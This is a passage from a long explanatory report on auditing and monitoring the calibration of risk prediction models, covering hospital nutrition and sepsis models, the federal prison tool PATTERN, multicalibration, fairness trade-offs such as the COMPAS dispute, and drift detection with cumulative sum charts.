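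The hospital could easily reverse this by lowering the threshold from 50% to 24%. Logistic recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so the lower threshold would flag exactly the same people as before. Liou and colleagues expected lower thresholds to improve sensitivity but left testing this to future research. The corrected scale also makes the choice of threshold clearer. Flagging patients at a true risk of 50% assumes that an unnecessary dietitian visit does as much harm as a necessary one does good, while flagging them at 24% assumes that the benefit is about three times the harm. The lower threshold is easier to defend when the harm is a short examination.

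The Brier scores that Liou and colleagues report, 0.26 before recalibration and 0.21 after (lower is better), don't fit the audit's other figures. Giving every patient a probability of 24% would score 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.18. The original model could have scored worse than that because its probabilities were so inflated. But the recalibrated model's predictions were within three points of the smoothed curve everywhere, and it ranked patients well, so its ordinary Brier score would have to be below 0.18.

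The methods section describes the measure as a "rescaled" Brier score from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. The usual rescaled score measures improvement over the constant forecast, so higher scores are better. If the researchers used that version, 0.21 would be plausible for the recalibrated model, but 0.26 for the original would mean that recalibration made the model worse, which contradicts the other results. It is unclear what the researchers calculated. The finding of overestimation is based on the intercepts, slopes and curves, which do not depend on the Brier score.

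The auditors also included only patients whom a dietitian had assessed, so the data omit any malnourished patients who had low predictions and were never examined. The true sensitivity across the hospital could therefore be lower than 75%.

### The Epic Sepsis Model and the definition of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that calculates a sepsis score for every patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

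The best-known audit is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. Wong and colleagues checked calibration with plots and judged it poor.

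At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in only about 12% of the flagged hospitalizations. It occurred in 5.4% of the others, which is only slightly below the base rate of 7%, so the absence of an alert gave doctors little reassurance. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the cases in which an alert could have helped.

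Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about which patients had sepsis. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals use to record diagnoses for payment. The Michigan researchers counted patients who met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also counted patients with a diagnosis code, but only if signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction appeared within six hours of each other.

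Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) describes a Twitter thread in which he asked people not to mock Epic and argued that it deserved closer scrutiny because it both develops models and controls the platform hospitals run them on.

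A sepsis model's measured calibration depends on how sepsis is defined. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% probability of sepsis. Billing codes identify 100 of them as septic, and clinical criteria identify 60. The model is perfectly calibrated against the billing codes but overestimates risk by four percentage points against the clinical criteria.

Even so, the Michigan definition is better for judging an alarm. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis at some point during the stay, but an alarm is useful only if it sounds before staff notice the sepsis. The first version of the model made this problem worse by using antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

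*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) cites AUROCs for the first version at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. An audit at one hospital therefore could not have established how well the model worked elsewhere.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It developed this version using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires both a suspected infection and failing organs, and this moved Epic closer to its critics' position. Hospitals can tune the second version to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

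*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of the new version. It covers 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, in four health systems. Both versions scored the same patients, with the old one running in the background. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

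The researchers also found, for each site, the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These figures show that users should not read the 0-to-100 score as a percentage chance of sepsis. If a score of 37 meant at least a 37% chance of sepsis during the encounter, at least 37% of Emory's flagged encounters should have involved sepsis, but only 25% did. At all four sites, the percentage of flagged encounters that involved sepsis was below the threshold score. Tuttle and colleagues state that the score is not an absolute probability. Even after local tuning, the same threshold catches a different share of cases at different sites. A threshold of 30 would catch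 more than 60% of cases at Emory and fewer than 60% at Michigan.

Some of the improvement depends on which patients the auditors counted. On Epic's advice, they ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if a blood count was not yet available, and they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. An alarm might have helped few of these patients, who were already ill on arrival, but the published AUROC does not cover them.

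Choosing one score per patient may have inflated the error of MUST-Plus, and it had a large effect in Tuttle and colleagues' audit of 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston. They used the second version without local tuning. In the usual analysis, which counts each hospitalization once, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis.

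They then repeated the analysis from a doctor's point of view. At each hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and only about 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance because it selects the score based on when sepsis began, which a doctor would not know.

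The drop was smaller in the four-system study, where hospitals had tuned the model. When Wong and colleagues tested whether sepsis would begin within four hours of each score, the AUROC was still between 0.75 and 0.86, but only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis in that time. A hospital that wants to know how many alerts its staff will have to dismiss should ask for this score-by-score analysis. It should also ask for the exact outcome definition, since these two audits both used "Sepsis-3" but measured organ failure with different clinical scores.

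### PATTERN and the yearly audit required by law

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a points system called PATTERN to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. It adds up points for 15 characteristics, including age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programmes, and sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk. It has separate tools for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending. The general tools define reoffending as any new arrest, apart from most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody within three years.

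A prisoner's risk level can affect how long they stay in prison. Under the First Step Act of 2018, eligible prisoners can earn ten days of credit towards an earlier move out of prison for every 30 days they take part in programmes, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk. Prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before they can use their credits, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

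The Department of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* explains that Congress requires the Attorney General to review and validate the tool every year and publish the results. The first review, in January 2021, found errors in how officials had scored and coded several items. NPR later reported that mathematical mistakes and other flaws had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category, according to Connecticut Public (2022). The department rebuilt the tool, and the Bureau adopted version 1.3 in 2022.

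The latest revalidation that GAO identified is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Two outside consultants followed 40,293 people whom the Bureau released between October 2018 and September 2019. PATTERN's last assessment before release ranked them by risk fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.745 and 0.776 across all four tools. The first assessment in prison gave lower AUROCs, between 0.709 and 0.748, over the same follow-up periods.

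PATTERN does not output a probability, so auditors cannot draw an ordinary calibration plot. The closest substitute is the share of people in each risk category who reoffended. Among men assessed with the general tool, that share was 10% at minimum risk, 31% at low risk, 59% at medium risk and 78% at high risk. The categories are in the right order, but auditors cannot check whether "low" is accurate because no probability is attached to it. An official who takes "low" to mean a 10% chance of reoffending would greatly underestimate the actual rate of 31%.

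The consultants could still test whether the same score means the same thing for different people. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts reoffending from the PATTERN score and from race or ethnicity. If the score has the same meaning for everyone, race adds nothing. On the general tools, it added a good deal. The table gives the average difference in the chance of reoffending, in percentage points, compared with white people with the same score:

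| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9 |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 |

A negative number means that PATTERN overpredicts a group's risk relative to that of white people. For example, at a score where half of white men reoffend, the regression implies that about 42% of Black men and 66% of Native American men do. There were only 96 Asian women, so their figure is uncertain and could be due to chance. The other seven differences are probably too large to be due to chance.

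Because the tool does not assign a particular rate to each score, the audit can only compare groups with each other. It cannot show whether the scores are right for white people and too high for Black people, or too low for white people and right for Black people. The violent tool for men showed the opposite pattern, with Black men 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offence. The claim that PATTERN overpredicts for Black people is therefore true only of the general tools.

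Yearly publication has exposed the problem but not solved it. The gap for Black women grew from 6.9 points among people released in the previous year to 7.9 points, and the gap for Black men also widened. The gap for Hispanic men narrowed from about 6 points to 4.3. In 2022 the Attorney General moved the boundaries between risk categories on the general tools, which reduced racial differences in how people were categorized. But moving the boundaries, like changing the threshold for MUST-Plus, does not change the risk that a given score represents, so people from different groups with equal scores still had unequal chances of reoffending.

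PATTERN did not come into use until January 2020, after everyone in the study had left prison. The consultants calculated the scores afterwards from older records, so the audit tested what the formula would have produced, not what staff entered. The two can differ. For instance, the consultants treated people on a waiting list for a high-school equivalency course as not enrolled, while the Bureau counts them as participants. GAO notes that prison staff calculated reassessment scores by hand until August 2021.

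The audit also counts arrests rather than convictions as reoffending. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, the audit will record more reoffending in that group. The National Institute of Justice acknowledges this concern, and the Bureau is working with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on new convictions. In January 2026, GAO reported that it was too soon to know whether researchers could use the data.

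The next revalidation was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include prisoners whom staff had scored with PATTERN before release. Seventeen months after the August 2024 report was published, GAO still listed it as the most recent one. The Bureau still uses the tool, according to its policy document *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026). A separate requirement to report to Congress each year on how the Act is working expired in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider extending it.

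### The confidence that language models state

Auditors can apply the same check to a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, if it attaches a percentage to its answers. The event being predicted is that the answer is correct. If a model is 90% confident in 200 answers and 120 of them are correct, its confidence is 30 percentage points too high for that group. The auditor asks questions with known answers, so there is no need to wait three years for outcomes, as there is with PATTERN. However, the choice of questions can decide the result. A model that attaches 90% to every answer will look overconfident if the questions are hard and underconfident if they are easy. The auditor therefore needs questions like those real users ask. The auditor also needs a written rule for marking partly correct answers.

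## Can a model be calibrated overall and wrong for particular groups?

It can, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a hospital's model gives 1,000 patients a 30% probability of an emergency return, and 300 of them come back. This point is on the diagonal of a calibration plot. But 100 of the 500 women return (20%), and 200 of the 500 men do (40%). If the hospital offers follow-up visits to patients with a predicted risk above 35%, none of these men get one, although their actual risk is 40%. With a threshold of 25%, all the women get one, although their actual risk is 20%.

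Calibration within groups rules this out. It requires that for every group g and every probability p that the model issues,

P(event | prediction = p, group = g) = p

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if 30% means one risk for men and another for women, a decision-maker who knows this has a clear incentive to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. The audits of MUST-Plus and PATTERN found such differences by sex and race.

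Recalibrating the model on all patients together would not help, because it replaces every 30% with the same new number. Recalibrating separately by sex would give 40% for men and 20% for women. Separate recalibration can also change how the model ranks patients, which ordinary recalibration cannot do.

### Calibration error along one variable

Some errors vary with a continuous quantity such as age, which has no obvious cutoffs between groups. Kelly and Smyth, in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, measure these errors by sorting cases by age instead of by prediction. In each age band, they compare the model's average confidence (the probability it assigns to its yes-or-no answer being correct) with how often it was right. They then average the gaps, as in the ECE.

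One of their models detects cardiovascular disease from patient records. After recalibration by Platt's method, its ECE was only 0.74% and its calibration plot was close to the diagonal, but its calibration error across age groups was 2.04%. The model was underconfident by five percentage points or more for younger patients and overconfident for older ones.

The gap was much larger in a model that predicts from 1994 census records whether a person earns more than $50,000:

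| | ECE | Error by age |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.67% | 20.67% |
| After ordinary recalibration | 1.65% | 9.59% |
| After recalibration by age | 1.64% | 2.11% |

The two errors were equal at first because the model was overconfident at every age, so no errors cancelled out. Ordinary recalibration lowered its confidence by about the same amount for everyone, which left it overconfident for people between 35 and 65, whose incomes were harder to predict, and underconfident for everyone else. Kelly and Smyth then used a decision tree to split people by age and recalibrated the model separately for each group, which removed most of the remaining error. They also prove that for a yes-or-no outcome, a model with an ECE of zero can still have an error of up to 25 percentage points along some variable.

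### Multicalibration

A model can also be calibrated for a group but unfair to people within it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender whose customers in a poor community seldom repay. The lender's model could give everyone there the community's average chance of repayment. The model would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but the lender would turn away members who were likely to repay, even if their records clearly distinguished them from their neighbours.

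Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, in every one of a large collection of groups. The groups can overlap, and they can be any that a simple rule picks out from the data, such as "over 60, diabetic and living alone". Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a prediction for each person. The original version gives everyone 50%, but an existing model's predictions also work.
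2. Take one group and one narrow band of predictions, such as women with predictions near 30%. Skip the combination if it contains too few people.
3. Compare the average prediction with the observed frequency. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift all these people's predictions by the difference.
4. Repeat for every group and band until none needs a correction.

The repetition is necessary because groups overlap, so a correction for women can worsen the calibration for older people. The process always ends, because every correction reduces the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount.

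In the hospital example, suppose that half of the men and half of the women are older, and that the algorithm checks four groups: women, men, younger patients and older patients.

| | Actual risk | Original prediction | After correction by sex | After correction by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Older women | 30% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Younger men | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
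| Older men | 50% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The final predictions are correct for all four rows, although "younger women" was never one of the groups. The algorithm does not guarantee this. If the actual risks were 20% for younger women and older men and 40% for older women and younger men, the average risk would be 30% among women, men, younger patients and older patients alike. The algorithm would make no corrections, and its prediction of 30% would be wrong by ten percentage points for every patient. An auditor who checks sex and age separately would also miss this error.

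Multicalibration needs a lot of data, partly because each correction determines which combinations the algorithm checks next. If the algorithm uses the same records throughout, it can correct for chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding random noise to the comparisons, a technique from privacy research. They also prove that multicalibration can raise a model's squared error only slightly, and that large corrections reduce it.

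### When multicalibration helped

Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five datasets of ordinary records, such as loan defaults and mortgage applications, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They judged each model by its calibration error in the worst-calibrated group.

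Logistic regression, random forests and simple neural networks, which tend to be well calibrated overall, were often well calibrated in the groups too after ordinary training alone. On a survey of medical visits, a neural network had a worst-group error of 8.6 percentage points, and the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues raised it to 10.4. The mortgage data were an exception, with gains of three to seven points.

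Models that were badly calibrated initially gained more from multicalibration. On the medical survey, it reduced the worst-group error of naive Bayes, a simple method that often gives extreme probabilities, from 28.7 to 10.4 points. But isotonic recalibration, which does not use the groups, reduced it to 12.2. Multicalibration was more useful for large models of images and text, where the same algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, once from 7 points to 2.

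The algorithms also had drawbacks. They needed records that the developers could otherwise have used to train the model, and in one mortgage experiment, improving group calibration lowered accuracy by about 2%. Results depended heavily on the algorithm's settings, and finding good ones could take hours. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic recalibration first and checking whether the worst-group error is then acceptable.

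Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *MCGrad*. At Meta, where they work, they found that many engineers struggled to say which groups mattered. Their method needs only a list of characteristics, such as age and country, and uses decision trees to search for combinations where the predictions are wrong. On 11 public datasets, it reduced their measure of multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic recalibration. In live tests at Meta, it beat Platt's method on 24 of 27 models.

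The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the error in a few named groups, while Tax and colleagues searched many more groups and measured the strength of the evidence that an error exists. In their datasets of more than a million people, that evidence can be very strong even when the error is trivial. The live tests compared the models' general performance, not their calibration for any protected group. These tests are good evidence that the method improves predictions, but weaker evidence that isotonic recalibration leaves particular groups with seriously wrong probabilities.

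### Why calibrated scores can have unequal error rates

Calibration within groups is one idea of fairness. Another is that the model should make mistakes equally often in each group. The two usually conflict when the groups have different base rates.

Suppose a model gives every person a score of either 0.6 or 0.2, and both scores are perfectly calibrated in two groups of 100 people. Group A has 50 people at each score. Group B has 20 people at 0.6 and 80 at 0.2. An official flags everyone with a score of 0.6:

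| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| Flagged, event happens | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, no event | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, event happens | 10 | 16 |
| Not flagged, no event | 40 | 64 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

In both groups, 60% of flagged people have the event, so a flag indicates the same risk in each. But people who will not have the event are three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, and people who will have it are more than twice as likely to be missed in group B as in group A.

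The official could equalise the false positive rates by also flagging a random quarter of the people in group B who scored 0.2. That would add 16 false positives and bring group B's rate to 33%. But the official would then be flagging 20 people with a 20% risk in group B and nobody with the same risk in group A. The false negative rates would also still differ, at 25% and 43%.

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves that this conflict is general. If a flag is equally reliable in two groups with different base rates, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. The reason is visible in a formula that holds for any group with base rate f:

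false positive rate = f / (1 − f) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

PPV is the positive predictive value (60% in both groups above). If PPV and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have a higher false positive rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. Let x be a group's average score among people without the event, and y the average among people with it. In group A these are 0.33 and 0.50, and in group B 0.24 and 0.37. Calibration makes the average score equal to the base rate, so

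f × y + (1 − f) × x = f

which gives x / (1 − y) = f / (1 − f). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1. They also show that approximate versions of these conditions can hold together only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result applies equally to scores that people assign without a computer.

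### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict was central to the argument over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of being arrested again. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased against Black defendants. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, one of the main complaints was that COMPAS was more likely to label Black defendants as higher risk than they turned out to be, and white defendants as lower risk. Later analysts objected to ProPublica's methods and found that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

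Both findings can be true. If rearrest rates differ between the groups, no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides, so the dispute is partly about which kind of fairness matters more. A judge comparing two defendants with the same score needs it to indicate the same chance of rearrest for both. A defendant who would not have been arrested again has reason to care about the false positive rate.

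Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with a weather example. A forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The mayor of the rainy city complains that the forecaster gave its two sunny days a much higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days. But the forecasts were as good as possible, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Unequal error rates therefore don't necessarily indicate discrimination.

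However, the example assumes that the forecaster used all the available information and that the records of rain are correct. Both assumptions may be false for a court score. The score can be calibrated for a racial group even if, like the lender's model, it leaves out facts that separate low-risk members from the rest, and arrests are an imperfect record of crime. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also accept that past discrimination can sometimes justify deliberately favouring a group, even when the probabilities are right. Equal calibration therefore answers the claim that the same score means different things for Black and white defendants, but it does not show that the score is fair.

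### Small groups and chance findings

Checking more groups finds more hidden errors, but it also produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 separate groups in a perfectly calibrated model, and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The number of possible groups also grows quickly with the number of characteristics used to define them. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 59,049 possible groups, because a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each one.

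A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but this makes real errors harder to detect. If a prediction of 30% is correct for a group of 100 patients, the observed frequency will usually be within 9 points of it. An observed frequency of 20% would therefore count as an error if this were the only group tested. With 20 groups, the corrected margin is about 14 points, so the same 10-point gap would not count as an error. In a group of 500, the corrected margin is about 6 points, so it still would. Naming a few important groups before looking at the outcomes helps, as does checking any other suspicious group on new records.

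Reporting only the worst group's result can also mislead when groups are small. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts which Californian households own a tablet computer, using up to 1,000 automatically generated groups, some with as few as ten households. They measured each group's error as the largest total gap between outcomes and predictions over any range of predictions, divided by the group's size. Isotonic recalibration clearly improved the model, yet the worst group's error rose from 0.41 to 0.53. Both figures were only about twice what chance would produce in such small groups.

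They therefore weight each group's error by how precisely the data can measure it. A group of 100 people in a population of 10,000 gets roughly a tenth of the weight of the whole population. On this measure, recalibration reduced the error from 0.057 to 0.017. The error for all households together was only 0.004, about what chance would produce, so the recalibrated model was well calibrated overall but still wrong for at least one group.

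With this weighting, a mild error in a large group can hide a serious error in a small one. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes a similar problem with measures that multiply each group's error by its share of the population. If predictions are 30 points too low for 50 patients out of 10,000, such a measure gives an error of only 0.0015. The paper therefore also reports the calibration error within each group in its experiments.

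The choice between standard measures can affect the conclusion. Hansen and colleagues found that, for a decision tree on the medical survey, one multicalibration algorithm cut the worst group's ordinary ECE from 26 to 16 points but cut a smoothed version of the ECE only from 17 to 16.

### What a measure of multicalibration should capture

In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (2026), Derhake, Devic and colleagues set two requirements for a good measure of multicalibration error. It should reflect how far the predictions would have to move to become multicalibrated, and an auditor should be able to estimate it from a finite number of records. They show that the worst group's error, weighted by group size, can fail the first requirement because it can be tiny even when no small change to the predictions would halve it.

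An alternative measure, the distance to the nearest perfectly multicalibrated set of predictions, fails the second requirement. In the earlier example with risks of 20% and 40%, suppose the model uses only age and sex and predicts 30% for everyone. It is perfectly calibrated for women, men, younger patients and older patients, so its distance is zero. Now suppose the true risk for younger women is 20.001% instead of 20%. The averages for women and for younger patients are then slightly above 30%, so no single prediction for everyone is calibrated for all four groups. The only predictions that are calibrated for all four are the true risks, about ten points away. The distance jumps from zero to about ten points because of a difference that could be too small to detect in any finite set of records.

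Derhake and colleagues propose a smoothed version of this distance that does not jump. They show that it is equivalent to measuring how far the model is from calibration in the intersections of the groups, such as younger women and older men. In the example, the smoothed distance would be about ten points in both cases, the same as the error in each patient's prediction.

Intersections quickly become small, however. Ten overlapping groups can form 1,024 intersections, so a hospital with 1,000 records would average about one patient in each. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how much data developers need to build a multicalibrated model. For a short, fixed list of groups, halving the error takes about four times as many records, the same as for overall calibration. If the list grows as the error target becomes stricter, it takes about eight times as many.

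## How is calibration monitored after deployment?

A model that passes an audit can later lose its calibration, even if nobody changes it. This is called calibration drift. To detect it, an auditor has to repeat the check as new outcomes arrive. Unlike a single audit, this monitoring has to deal with outcomes that arrive late and false alarms from frequent checks.

### Why calibration drifts

The simplest cause of miscalibration after deployment is a change in the base rate. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on loans that the American company LendingClub made in 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. The recorded default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. The models ranked borrowers as well as before, but their expected calibration error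 (ECE) was 0.07 to 0.08. Adding one constant to the logit of every prediction removed 64% to 93% of that error.

One constant is enough if defaults become more common while defaulters and other borrowers keep the same characteristics, because every borrower's odds of default then rise by the same factor. With these default rates the factor is 1.64, so a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to an actual risk of 15%, and 30% would correspond to 41%. Base rates can also fall. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a cardiovascular model that slightly overestimated risk for later patients, consistent with a decline in cardiovascular disease in British primary care.

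A change in the mix of people can also cause drift, because errors that used to cancel out no longer do. In the earlier example, the model gave everyone a 30% risk, but the risk was 20% for women and 40% for men. If the share of men rises from half of the patients to 70%, the model will still predict 30%, but 34% of all patients will have the event.

The risk associated with the same patient characteristics sometimes changes, for instance because a treatment improves or a new guideline changes who receives a diagnosis. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models' ranking of patients remained stable, but their calibration worsened as the event rate and the relationship between patients' characteristics and the outcome changed.

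Finally, the data can change while the patients stay the same. A laboratory may start reporting results later in the day, or nurses may stop filling in a field on a form. The model then calculates a risk from incomplete information.

### Four hospital systems that nobody changed

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Their models, inputs and decision thresholds did not change during that time. In the table, the three figures for slope and AUROC are from the tests before deployment, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

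| System | Predicted event | Outcome lag | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1 to 3 days | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
| B | Sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 3 to 14 days | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| C | Confirmed diagnosis at a specialist clinic | 2 to 8 weeks | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days, predicted from scans | 7 to 30 days | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

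All four calibration slopes fell, so the predictions became too extreme. In systems A and B, this was clear within six months, when AUROC had fallen by only 0.01. A committee that checked only AUROC would probably have missed the problem. In system D, however, AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months while the slope was still compatible with 1.

The calibration intercepts also fell, from 0.02 to −0.36 in system A, but their meaning depends on how Kopanitsa calculated them, which the methods section does not specify. If the intercept was fitted separately from the slope, as is usual, system A's predictions became too high overall. If the two were fitted together, predictions below about 22% were too low and higher ones were too high. About 9% of system A's predictions were for patients who went to intensive care, so most of its predictions were probably below 22%.

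Kopanitsa then tested which other changes accompanied the falling slopes. In system A, the standardised association with the slope, where 0 means no association, was −0.42 for missing inputs, −0.35 for late data, −0.18 for changes in the base rate and −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. The demographics figure could be due to chance. In all four systems, the slope was clearly associated with missing inputs but not with changes in demographics. In systems A and B, the inputs that went missing more often were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and fields that staff complete during their work.

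These associations do not show that missing data caused the drift. Each system provided at most 24 months of data, and a separate change in hospital practice could have affected both the records and the outcomes. The systems are anonymous and come from a single organisation, so the rate of drift may differ elsewhere. The study also has no information on how much drift clinicians would tolerate. It does show that a model can drift substantially within months without any large change in who the patients are.

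### Outcome lag

Outcomes arrived within three days for system A but could take eight weeks for system C. Many other models have longer delays. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and auditors of the prison tool PATTERN wait three years to count new arrests. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time before outcomes arrive the blind period, and notes that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model.

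The lag can also bias the results. A death on day three enters the records at once, but nobody can confirm that a patient survived 30 days until day 30. An auditor who includes only cases with a known outcome will overestimate the death rate, and one who treats every open case as a survivor will underestimate it. It is safest to include only cases whose full time window has passed. The LendingClub data may have this problem, because the published records leave out loans that were still unresolved. Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in defaults was real.

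*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how delays in learning outcomes affected an alarm for a mental health model that made 300 predictions a day. The alarm was set to go off when the share of flags that were correct fell by more than 5%. When outcomes were available immediately, it went off soon after performance began to fall. A one-week delay in outcomes delayed the alarm by about a week. With delays of months to a year, the alarm had not gone off by the end of the simulation.

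### False alarms from repeated checks

A hospital that tests calibration at the 5% level on each day's new cases can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) if the model stays calibrated. Monthly checks also produce false alarms, though fewer. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) simulated 36 monthly estimates of a slope that never changed, each with a 95% interval. In about 85% of the simulations, at least one interval excluded the true value.

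Using a stricter significance level for each check has the same drawback as when an auditor tests many groups, and the hospital also has to fix the number of checks in advance. Methods designed for continuous monitoring avoid this by accumulating evidence from case to case.

### Cumulative sum charts

Factories have used cumulative sum charts, or CUSUM charts, since the 1950s to detect small, lasting changes in production. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapted the method to calibration. The user first chooses an error worth detecting, such as actual odds that are twice the predicted odds. Each new case then receives a score:

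W = ln( probability of the outcome if the model has that error / probability of the outcome if it is calibrated )

The chart keeps a running total S that cannot fall below zero:

new S = max(0, old S + W)

Suppose the model gives a patient a 20% risk. If the actual odds were twice as high, the risk would be 33%. The patient's score is ln(0.333 / 0.2), or 0.51, if the event happens, and ln(0.667 / 0.8), or −0.18, if it does not. Each score is added to a running total that cannot fall below zero, so a long period of good calibration does not delay detection of a new problem. If the second, fourth and fifth of five such patients have the event, the total after each patient is 0, 0.51, 0.33, 0.84 and 1.35. The average score per patient is −0.04 if the model is calibrated, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the odds have doubled, the average is +0.05 and the total climbs.

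An alarm sounds when the total passes a control limit. The software sets this limit by simulating thousands of outcomes as if the model's predictions were correct, then finding a total that the simulations rarely exceed. In tests on simulated data, Franck and colleagues chose a limit that a calibrated model would exceed about once in 200 time points. When the odds had doubled or halved, or the predictions had become too extreme or not extreme enough by a similar factor, the alarm sounded after an average of 28 to 43 cases if they arrived one at a time. With three cases at each time point, it sounded after an average of 16 to 20 time points.

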